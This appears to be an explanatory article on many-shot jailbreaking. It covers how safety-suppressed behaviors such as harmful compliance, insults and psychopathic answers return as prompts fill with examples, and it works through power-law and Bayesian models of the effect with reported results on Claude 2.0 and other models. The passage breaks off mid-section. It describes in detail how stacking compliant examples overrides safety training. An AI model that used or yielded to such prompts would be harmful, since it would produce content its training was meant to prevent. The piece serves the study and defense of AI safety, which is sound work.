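# How Suppressed Behaviors Return in Safety-Trained Language Models as Examples Accumulate in the Prompt

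## Suppressed behavior and learning from examples in the prompt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their abilities by learning to predict text. Their developers then train them to act as assistants. This includes safety training, which makes a model unlikely to insult users, help with crimes or profess cruel attitudes. A suppressed behavior is something a model could do after the first stage of training but that its developers later trained it not to do. Such a behavior can return without any change to the model. When the prompt, the text a model receives, contains many examples of an assistant showing the behavior, the model becomes more likely to show it again.

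The first work on this effect used short prompts. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) reported that a few examples of an assistant complying with malicious requests could make a model comply too, and that a few examples of refusals made models more robust. Much longer prompts soon became practical. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the return of suppressed behavior under dozens to hundreds of examples.

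### From predicting text to answering as an assistant

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of documents and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that actually come next. The result is called a base model. It treats an instruction as more text to complete, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, so it may continue a question with an answer or with more questions.

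Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Post-training is the later training that shapes the assistant, and an instruct model is the same network after post-training. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues turned the base model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. They first used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations (prompts paired with good responses). They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank several of the model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. An algorithm adjusts the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly.

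*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for training a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, without a separate reward model. The method raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the outcome, such as whether software passes its tests (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

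Recent models are still trained in this basic order. The instruct version described in *Olmo 3* (2025) goes through supervised, preference and reinforcement stages after base training, and Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September 2026) underwent "substantial post-training" after pretraining. Some developers, including Olmo's, publish the base model and a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from each later stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) used the Olmo checkpoints to follow the effects of post-training step by step. Such comparisons are useful for studying suppressed behavior because the base model shows which behaviors were present before post-training.

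### The context window and in-context learning

In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior in response to examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the first full account of it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, using GPT-3. They gave the model prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as removing stray symbols from a word, followed by a new case. Researchers call each worked example a "shot". Performance rose with the number of shots, and more steeply in larger models.

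The context window, the most text a model can take in at once, limits how many examples fit in a prompt. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens could hold 10 to 100 examples of a typical task. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows of about 4,000 tokens were usual at the start of 2023, and by spring 2024 some models accepted 1,000,000 tokens or more.

A harmless example shows how this affects a suppressed behavior. An instruct model is asked whether it would make a callous statement, such as that other people's grief is tiresome, and must answer yes or no. It nearly always answers no. If the prompt instead begins with *n* similar questions, each answered yes, and ends with a question about a new callous statement, the model becomes more likely to answer yes to the last question as *n* grows.

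Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used questions of this type. Each of their personality data sets holds 1,000 statements. The answer that matches the trait is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half, so a model cannot match the trait just by favoring one word. The researchers read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the model's output, so they did not have to judge free text. They chose these datasets because they expected the behavior to go from rare to nearly certain within 128 examples, so other behaviors may well need more examples.

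### Rare without being gone

Suppose an instruct model gives the callous answer with probability 0.01. A tester who draws twenty answers will see no callous ones about four times in five. If the probability is 0.0001, a tester who draws a thousand answers will still see none about nine times in ten. Counting bad answers is therefore a poor way to tell a rare behavior from an absent one, or to notice that a rare behavior has become a hundred times more likely.

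Researchers get around this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a model gives to a response. A probability of 0.01 gives an NLL of 4.6, and lower values mean a more likely response. Anil and colleagues noted that measurements based on log-probabilities detect changes even when the behavior is still too rare to appear in samples. A related measure is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99, which gives log-odds of −4.6.

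| Probability of the callous answer | NLL | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 1 to 9,999 | −9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 to 99 | −4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 to 1 | +4.6 |

While a behavior is rare, its log-odds rise by about as much as its NLL falls. Once the behavior is common, the NLL flattens out near zero while the log-odds keep rising.

One reason training leaves a behavior at a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, and not at zero, is that developers often want the model to keep the knowledge behind it. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but should certainly not assert it in half of its answers. On this view, post-training selects behavior from a much wider stock of knowledge, which remains in the model.

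Another reason lies in the mathematics of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The usual objective rewards good answers but also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model, normally the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to this problem. The trained model's probability for an answer is the reference model's probability times the exponential of the answer's reward divided by β, a number that sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. A final rescaling makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of a callous answer *c* with a kind answer *k*:

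$$\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi(k)} = \log\frac{\pi_0(c)}{\pi_0(k)} + \frac{r(c)-r(k)}{\beta}$$

Here π is an answer's probability after training, π₀ is its probability under the reference model, and r is its reward. The log-odds between two answers after training equal their log-odds under the reference model plus the difference in their rewards divided by β. If the reference model gave both answers equal probability and the callous answer has a reward lower by 4.6β, the odds of the callous answer against the other are 1 to 99 after training. A larger reward gap lowers the odds further, but no finite gap makes them zero.

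This describes the ideal solution, which real training only approximates. It also applies to each prompt separately. A reward gap of 4.6β on a question asked on its own doesn't determine the gap when the same question follows two hundred callous answers, and the training data may have contained no prompts like that.

### Personas as hypotheses about who is speaking

Pretraining documents come from many writers, and a model predicts a text better if it can infer what sort of person wrote it. A persona is a character whose words the model predicts. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, define it more narrowly as the traits, values and style that persist across documents from one speaker. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, post-training then selects and refines one such character, the assistant.

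If that is roughly right, a model partway through a prompt has to guess who is talking, and Bayes' rule describes how that guess should change with the examples. The prior is the probability of each hypothesis before any examples, which is very high for the helpful assistant and very low for a callous character. The likelihood is how well each hypothesis predicts the examples. Combining the two gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after the examples. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposed that in-context learning in general works this way, with the model inferring a concept that all the examples share.

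If the prior odds of the callous character are 1 to 99, and each callous answer in the prompt is twice as probable from that character as from the assistant, then each example doubles the odds, which adds about 0.7 to the log-odds. The odds are 64 to 99 after six examples and 128 to 99 after seven, at which point the callous character is more probable than the assistant. With prior odds of 1 to 9,999, this would take fourteen examples, so a prior about a hundred times smaller only doubles the number of examples needed.

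The factor of two is made up to keep the arithmetic simple. Real examples differ in length and in how informative they are, so *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates from data how much an example counts.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) provides some evidence of this sort of updating. G. had an instruct model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarize news articles as a pirate, a dragon, a librarian and nineteen other characters, then compared how well the assistant persona and each character's own persona predicted the resulting text. The difference was large for the pirate and the dragon but very small for the librarian, so the pirate and dragon texts are strong evidence that someone other than the assistant is speaking. When the model read such a text as the assistant, its per-token surprisal began high and declined only as the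 text went on, as one would expect if evidence were gradually shifting the model away from its prior. G. did not trace the circuits responsible, and the evidence for Bayesian inference here is correlational.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) formalized a similar idea as a theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write a model's output as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved with weight α and one well-behaved with weight 1 − α. If α is small but above zero, and the two components keep predicting noticeably different sentences however long the text gets, then some prompt exists that brings the model arbitrarily close to the ill-behaved component, and the probability of the unwanted behavior grows with the length of the prompt. The proof is sound for such mixtures, but how closely a real network resembles one is a difficult empirical question,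 because nobody knows a pretrained model's true prior over personas. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out that without a known prior, there is no correct posterior to check the model against. Researchers have to infer both from behavior.

### Removal or delay

The main question is whether post-training removes a suppressed behavior or only raises the number of examples needed to bring it back. In Arora and colleagues' Bayesian framing, training might lower the prior of the unwanted pattern and leave the model's knowledge of it intact, or it might change that knowledge. Either change would make the behavior rare in everyday use, but long prompts can distinguish them. Enough examples should restore the behavior fully if training lowered only the prior, but if it damaged the knowledge, the behavior should return only partially, however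 many examples are added.

Even a full return does not quite settle whether training had only suppressed the behavior, because examples can also teach a model something new. In one test, Bigelow and colleagues swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", so the model had to learn the new scheme from the prompt. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether examples teach a task or help the model recognize one it already knows. How quickly a behavior returns, compared with the base model, is therefore better evidence than the return alone.

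If delay is the better description, its length in the two-character calculation depends on the starting log-odds and how far each example moves them. Post-training or model size could affect either. The length of the delay matters in practice because the examples must fit in the context window. A behavior that returns only after five hundred examples could not return in a window of 2,048 tokens, but a window of a million tokens has ample room for that many.

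Minder and colleagues worry that values introduced only after pretraining can end up as "a thin overlay". The number of examples a model withstands may be partly informative about this, since a model that starts with more of its probability on the trained assistant should take more examples to shift. But the number also depends on how far each example moves the model. A model that starts far from the callous character and moves a long way with each example can withstand the same number as one that starts close and moves slowly.

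## How the probability rises with the number of examples

Researchers can directly measure how a suppressed behavior returns as they add examples to the prompt. Anil and colleagues did this in 2024 with models from 2023, mainly Anthropic's Claude 2.0. Those models and their exact numbers are now outdated, but later studies still start from the curve that Anil and colleagues fitted.

### Three test sets and two measures

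One test set contained requests that break AI companies' usage policies, in four categories: violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. Another contained yes/no questions about malign personality traits, mainly psychopathy. For a third, the researchers paired 568 innocent questions with insulting answers, so only the answers showed the suppressed behavior.

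Each prompt contained *n* examples in random order and ended with a new question, normally from the same test set. Anil and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. For the response rate, they let the model answer and had Claude 2.0 classify each answer as a refusal or as potentially harmful. The classifier was right on about 98% of 2,000 answers that people had labeled by hand. For the NLL, they took a harmful answer prepared in advance and added up the NLLs of its tokens, without having the model write anything. A language model processes text from left to right, so one run over a long prompt gives the NLL of every answer in it, each with a different number of examples before it. Measuring a whole curve therefore takes little compute.

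The paper sums up the results on Claude 2.0 as no effect at 5 examples and a consistent one at 256. The rates that Anil and colleagues tabulate for the policy-breaking requests, in percent, show a more gradual change:

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
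| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

Each percentage is based on 256 answers, so 0.4% is a single harmful answer and the differences among the top rows are not meaningful. Anil and colleagues saw no plateau up to their longest prompts, which were nearly 70,000 tokens. The deception results clearly support this, since the rate rose by 21 points between 128 and 205 examples. The discrimination rate rose by only 3 points over the same range, which is about the size of the sampling error, so that curve may already have been leveling off.

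Other behaviors returned with fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples, but needed 256 to do so more than 90% of the time. On the psychopathy questions, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time with more than 128 examples. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the behavior, even within one model.

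A separate group within the team repeated the experiment with its own code on HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of 200 requests. The best other method in HarmBench's published results had reached 2% on that model.

### The fitted curve

Anil and colleagues fitted their curves to the NLL, which registers changes even in very rare behavior. Averaged over questions, it follows the same simple formula on all three test sets:

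$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

K is the value that the curve falls toward as the number of examples grows. C is the curve's height above K after one example, because 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent α determines how fast the curve falls. Each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the curve's height above K by 2 to the power −α, which is 0.71 for α = 0.5 and 0.62 for α = 0.7.

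This relationship, where one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, is a power law. If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's intercept is log C, and α, which researchers call the slope, is how steeply it falls. If K is above zero, the line levels off. On the psychopathy questions, the curves of all five models became straight once there were enough examples.

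Rearranging the formula gives the number of examples at which the NLL reaches a chosen target L:

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{L-K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

If L is at or below K, no number of examples is enough, because the curve levels off before reaching the target. A high floor K would suggest that training removes the behavior, while a high C or a small α only lengthens the delay before it returns.

We can calculate when the suppressed answer to a yes/no question reaches a probability of one half, which is an NLL of 0.693. The values of C and α below are invented for illustration, and K is zero.

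| C | α | Probability after 1 example | After 16 | After 64 | After 256 | Examples needed for one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 52 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 208 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.00005 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 45 |

Raising C from 5 to 10 makes the answer about 150 times less likely after one example but only quadruples the number of examples needed, because with α = 0.5 that number grows as the square of C. With a very flat curve, say α = 0.1, doubling C would multiply the number of examples by 1,024. Anil and colleagues write that the number of examples grows exponentially with the intercept, which is equivalent because their intercept is on a logarithmic axis.

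The two curves with C = 10 have the same value at one example, so a test with very short prompts could not distinguish the two models, yet one needs 208 examples and the other 45 to reach the same probability. Researchers have therefore studied how both the slope and the height of the curves vary with model size and further training. Anil and colleagues give no error bars because they chose to cover more data sets instead, so small differences between their fitted slopes deserve little weight.

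### Harmless tasks follow the same kind of curve

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning applied to unwanted behavior. They tested this by measuring the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of answers to six public question sets unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common sense, as they added examples. These curves also followed power laws. However, the harmless tests used the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0, while the harmful ones used finished assistants. Many unrelated processes also produce power laws, so the similarity between the curves is fairly weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

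Other work makes the suspicion more plausible. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue that any model trained to predict the next token should get better as its context grows, if it learns from a mixture of sources and has only the text so far to tell it which one it is reading. They reproduced a power-law fall in the loss (the average NLL per token) on synthetic data. The pattern also appears outside human language. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) tested Evo2, a model trained on DNA, and the language model Qwen3 with 1 to 128 examples of a harmless task. Averaged over each family of models, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of examples.

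Accuracy doesn't always keep rising, though. On tables of harmless data, *MachineLearningLM* (2025) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose only about 1.8% between 8 and 512 examples and fell after 64, while GPT-5-mini's rose about 4.7%. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on a wide range of tasks. Its translations from English into Bemba improved almost steadily up to 997 examples, but its summaries on one news data set got worse after 50.

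Anil and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation for the power law, based on induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that collects information from earlier tokens, giving some more weight than others. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it, which allows a model to continue a repeated sequence. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the standard work on these heads, measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th.

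The explanation rests on a simplified network that works in three stages:

1. The early layers gather the content of each example onto its last token.
2. A single attention head averages these *n* summaries, giving each the same weight.
3. The later layers answer the final question, and the examples affect them only through that average.

An average over *n* randomly chosen examples differs from the long-run average by an amount that shrinks as 1/√n. Small deviations in opposite directions cancel out in expectation, so the remaining effect is proportional to the squared deviation, which shrinks as 1/n. The gap between the answer's probability and its limit therefore also shrinks as 1/n. If that limit is above zero, the NLL approaches its own limit at the same rate, which is a power law with α = 1. The same result can also arise because attention heads usually put some attention on a marker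 at the very start of the prompt, and the marker's share shrinks roughly as 1/n as examples are added.

Both routes fix the exponent at 1, but the slopes Anil and colleagues fitted vary with model size. With C = 10, K = 0 and an exponent of 1, a yes/no answer would reach a probability of one half after only 14 examples. The simplified network shows how averaging could produce a power law, but it doesn't explain the slopes of real models. Anil and colleagues left testing these mechanisms to future work.

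### Zero examples

The formula gives an infinite NLL at n = 0, which cannot be right for a model that gives every answer some probability. The intercept is the fitted value after one example, although Anil and colleagues describe it as the likelihood of the behavior with no examples. The two can differ because a single example can change the model's behavior. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1. One example raised Qwen2.5 14B's score from 0.078 to 0.136, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 0.080 to 0.085.

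An appendix to the paper by Anil and colleagues contains a version of the formula that stays finite:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\left(1+\frac{n}{n_c}\right)^{-\alpha} + K$$

With no examples, this formula gives C + K, and when *n* is much larger than n_c, it behaves like the original. It fitted the psychopathy results of an older family of Anthropic models well, even at small *n*, but the researchers acknowledge that the good fit may be due only to the extra parameter. Arora and colleagues derived a rival formula from Bayes' rule and compared it with these power laws.

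The choice of formula matters when extrapolating from short prompts. If n_c = 10, α = 0.7 and K = 0, going from one example to two lowers the NLL by 6%, but going from 500 to 1,000 lowers it by 38%. Fitting a straight line to the first few examples would therefore badly overestimate how many the model can withstand.

### Long answers and the choice of judge

For the policy-breaking requests, Anil and colleagues plot NLLs of roughly 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 means a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, yet with 64 examples Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to between 14% and 37% of these requests. This is possible because a harmful answer can be written in countless ways, and the NLL measures the probability of only one. A target of 0.693 therefore makes sense for a yes/no question but is useless for an answer several paragraphs long.

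The NLL of a long answer also falls when a model merely picks up the length, tone and phrasing of the examples. If each token of a 300-token answer becomes 7% more likely, the total NLL drops by about 20 and that exact answer becomes several hundred million times more probable, though the model may be no more likely to comply than before.

Agarwal and colleagues found that a model's performance on harmless tasks can rise or fall without a matching change in the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a particular answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved fewer problems on MATH and GPQA, two sets of hard questions, when the prompt held more than 125 examples, but the NLL of the reference solutions did not go up. In another test, examples from MATH improved its performance on easier arithmetic problems while the NLL stayed almost flat.

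One remedy is to also measure the NLL of a harmless answer in the same style, since picking up the style should lower both NLLs. Yes/no questions already provide this comparison. Learning to answer in one word can lower the NLL of "yes", but it also makes "no" more likely and leaves the log-odds between them unchanged. The yes/no results are therefore the best evidence that the behavior itself becomes more likely.

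Response rates avoid the problem of relying on a single answer, but they depend on who or what judges the answers. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers repeatedly gave a model the same requests. The success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 50% according to a judge based on the language model Qwen3, and 42% according to people who read the answers informally.

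Orgad and colleagues point out that when a prompt is full of harmful examples, a search for refusal phrases counts garbled or off-topic text as a success, and a judge that looks for harmful content may count passages the model has simply repeated from the prompt. They instead scored whether an answer both complied with the request and was specific to it. The score for Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, rose from 0.08 with no examples to 0.43 with 64, then stayed at about that level up to 256. The scores for Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, also from 2024, rose more slowly, to 0.29 and 0.24, and were still rising at 256. Each figure is the average, over 400 requests, of the best score from three attempts at each request, so single attempts would score lower.

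Llama's curve could be leveling off because it has a floor above zero, because a model of this size cannot give very specific answers, or because the model handles long prompts badly. Scores of this kind are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

### Averages over many questions

The average curve can be smooth even if the model changes abruptly on each question. Suppose the suppressed answer's NLL on each question stays at 5 until the prompt contains some threshold number of examples, then drops at once to almost zero. Suppose the thresholds differ between questions, and the share of questions still below theirs after *n* examples is 1/√n. The average NLL is then about 5/√n, which is the curve with C = 5 and α = 0.5 in the earlier table.

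The same average NLL curve can correspond to different behavior. The average NLL reaches 0.693 at 52 examples whether all questions follow the average curve or each has a sharp threshold. In the first case, the model gives the suppressed answer half the time at that point. In the second, it gives that answer nearly always on 86% of the questions and almost never on the rest. In general, the average probability is at least e^(−average NLL), so solving the formula for 0.693 gives the largest number of examples that the average probability could need to reach one half. The actual number may be much lower.

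Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the mathematics of a closely related case. They studied repeated attempts at a problem, with no examples added to the prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. Now average over many problems whose values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

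$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

The average failure rate falls as a power law with exponent close to 1, although the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially. After many attempts, nearly all the remaining failures come from the few problems with a very small chance *p* of being solved in one attempt, and these problems slow the average's decline. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent *b* appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p* to the power *b* − 1. The same reasoning applies to examples in a prompt if some questions respond to them much more slowly than others. The fitted α would then depend partly on the mix of questions in the test set, and a different set could give a different slope for the same model.

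Psychologists ran into this problem long ago. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts William Estes's warning that an average learning curve could arise from an infinite variety of individual ones. For example, people who discover a rule suddenly, but at different times, produce a gradual curve on average. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* cites an analysis of 475 people learning various skills, in which an exponential fitted better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases, but averaging biased the result toward the power law. In *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, Donner and Hardy (2015) examined 25,280 individual curves and found that several power laws joined end to end described them better than a single one, often with a brief drop in performance at the joins.

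Language models show signs of similar irregularities. When Agarwal and colleagues swapped the labels in a sentiment task, Gemini 1.5 Pro's confidence in its answers first fell and then rose sharply as they added examples. No simple power law can reproduce this dip. Bigelow and colleagues show that a sudden switch should occur if a model weighs two hypotheses and the evidence for one of them grows more slowly than the number of examples. The posterior for that hypothesis stays low for a long stretch and then climbs steeply when plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples.

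## The Bayesian account: examples as evidence about who is speaking

The power law describes how a suppressed behavior returns, but not why. The Bayesian account offers a reason by treating each callous answer in the prompt as evidence about who is answering. With a few added assumptions, it determines the whole curve of the behavior's return, including the number of examples at which a callous character becomes more probable than the assistant.

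The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues as the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference. They studied an artificial language in which each document comes from one hidden source, or concept, and each prompt strings together examples from a single concept. They proved that the weight of every wrong concept shrinks to zero as examples accumulate, as long as each example carries enough information about the concept to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples. They also trained small networks on documents from five concepts. The networks' accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but they failed on examples from five other concepts that were missing from the training data. In this setting, examples select among things a model has already learned, which by definition include any suppressed behavior.

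### From Bayes' rule to a curve

Suppose that either a callous character or the assistant is answering the yes/no questions. Before any examples, these two hypotheses have prior probabilities ρ₊ and ρ₋, which sum to one. The callous character gives the callous answer with probability P₊, and the assistant gives it with a much smaller probability P₋. The plus sign marks the character whose behavior the examples show, even though that behavior is bad.

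For every callous answer in the prompt, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the callous character by the likelihood ratio P₊/P₋. After *n* examples, the posterior odds are

$$\frac{\rho_+}{\rho_-}\left(\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)^{n}$$

On the log-odds scale, each example adds the same amount, ln(P₊/P₋).

These odds concern the speaker. The probability that the next answer is callous is an average of P₊ and P₋, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two characters. Substituting the posterior gives

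$$p(n)=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,n+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,n+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,n}+\rho_-P_-^{\,n}}$$

The denominator is the probability of the *n* callous answers already in the prompt, and the numerator is the probability of those answers followed by one more. As *n* grows, p(n) rises toward P₊.

Arora and colleagues prove this formula for any number of hypotheses, which they call tasks. To capture how much an example counts in practice, they add an efficiency coefficient K, which is unrelated to the floor K of the power law:

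$$p(n)=\frac{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn+1}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn+1}}{\rho_+P_+^{\,Kn}+\rho_-P_-^{\,Kn}}$$

The evidence weight, which is how far one example moves the log-odds, becomes K ln(P₊/P₋). K = 1 is exact Bayesian updating, and at K = 0.2 five examples move the odds as far as one would under exact updating. The law has four parameters to fit, one more than the power law, and fits measured curves about as well.

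The derivation treats the examples as identical, and as independent once the speaker is known. Real questions differ, and averaging over questions that tip at different points makes the curve less steep, so part of a low fitted K may come from the averaging. Independence also implies that the order of the examples does not matter, but when Xie and colleagues tested sets of four examples in all 24 orders, their networks' accuracy differed by 10–40% between orders of the same set. Bigelow and colleagues relax the assumption that every example counts equally and let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples.

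The law also assumes a fixed set of tasks, so examples can shift probability from one character to another, but they cannot create a new character or change how an existing one answers.

### The crossover point

At the crossover point N*, the callous character is exactly as probable as the assistant. Setting the posterior odds to one and solving for the number of examples gives

$$N^* = \frac{\ln(\rho_-/\rho_+)}{K\,\ln(P_+/P_-)}$$

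The numerator is the prior log-odds against the callous character, and the denominator is the evidence weight.

Suppose that P₊/P₋ = 3 and K = 0.2. The evidence weight is then 0.22, so every five examples triple the odds. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the crossover comes at about 21 examples. It comes at about 42 with odds of 1 to 10,000, and at about 63 with odds of 1 to 1,000,000. Each hundredfold cut in the prior odds delays the crossover by about 21 examples. Halving K would double all three crossover points.

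A ratio of 3 cannot describe a behavior that starts out rare and ends up common, because under this law the probability of the callous answer never rises above P₊ or falls below P₋. A suppressed yes/no behavior needs a much larger ratio. If P₊ = 0.81 and P₋ = 0.01, the ratio is 81, and K = 0.05 gives the same evidence weight and the same crossover points as before. The law then predicts these probabilities of a callous answer:

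| Prior odds | N* | No examples | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 21 | 0.018 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 42 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 63 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.29 | 0.79 |

Without examples, the lower two rows are practically the same, although their priors differ by a factor of a hundred. Nearly all the callous answers are then the assistant's own slips, which occur at the rate P₋ = 0.01, and almost none come from the callous character. We can therefore learn very little about the prior from a test without examples, whereas the crossover point shows the difference clearly. At the crossover, N*, the probability of a callous answer is halfway between P₊ and P₋, which is 0.41 here rather than 0.5.

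With these values and K = 1, four examples would overcome even a prior of one to a million. Claude 2.0 often needed dozens or hundreds, so K has to be far below 1 to match it. The model therefore gives each example much less weight than this simple two-character calculation implies.

### Exponential and slow saturation

Once the callous character is much more probable than the assistant, each further example shrinks the assistant's remaining probability by the same factor. The gap between the NLL and its final value, −ln P₊, shrinks by that factor too, so the NLL approaches that value exponentially. In the top row of the table, going from 40 to 80 examples shrinks the gap about 6,500-fold. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the gap would shrink only 1.4-fold.

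The curves also start differently. The Bayesian curve is nearly flat until the callous character has gained some probability, while the simple power law goes to infinity at zero examples. Arora and colleagues argue that formulas which level off at both ends fit real models better, and that the averaging proposed by Anil and colleagues therefore cannot be the real mechanism. That conclusion is too strong, because most of the differences in fit they found were not statistically significant. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) also reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model to which Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law.

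Bayes' rule limits how long a learner can keep predicting the answers badly. With K = 1, the probability of all the answers in the prompt is at least ρ₊ times their probability under the callous character, because that product is one term of the sum. Taking logarithms shows that the total NLL of the answers can exceed their total under the callous character by at most ln(1/ρ₊). For a prior of one in a million, this is 13.8, however long the prompt is. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* describes a bound of the same form, in which the in-context error for a mixture of N components is at most log(N)/τ after a text of length τ.

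A power law with C = 10, an exponent of 0.5 and no floor easily exceeds this limit. Its total NLL over the first 200 examples is about 269, and the total grows without bound as examples are added. An exact Bayesian learner choosing between two fixed characters could not follow such a curve for long.

A Bayesian learner can produce a power law, though, if its hypotheses form a continuous range. Suppose each possible character gives callous answers at its own fixed rate, and all rates between 0 and 1 are equally probable beforehand. After *n* callous answers in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The NLL is then close to 1/(n + 1), which is nearly a power law with an exponent of 1. The NLL falls slowly because some characters give callous answers almost every time, and it takes many examples to rule them out.

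The continuous version also changes how much protection a lower starting probability gives. Suppose the prior favors low rates, so that the probability of another callous answer after *n* examples is (n + 1)/(n + 1 + b), where a larger *b* means a stronger preference for low rates. If the probability of a callous answer starts at 0.01, it reaches one half after 98 examples. If it starts at 0.0001, it takes 9,998. Cutting the starting probability a hundredfold therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by about a hundred, whereas in the two-character version it added a constant 21. The protection from a low prior is thus weak and logarithmic only if the model already has a distinct callous character to switch to.

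Riechers and colleagues found both shapes on synthetic data. On sequences of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s between any two 0s, a trained network's loss approached its limit exponentially as the sequence grew longer. When the training data mixed very many sources, the loss fell as a power law, roughly as one over the length. Pretraining text comes from an enormous range of writers, many of them similar, so a slow, power-law decline is quite plausible for real models too.

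### A theorem about behaviors that remain possible

Wolf and colleagues derive a similar formula for free text, without assuming that the examples are identical. They assume a function that scores every sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good behavior, and define a model's behavior on a prompt as the expected score of the next sentence.

The theorem has three conditions:

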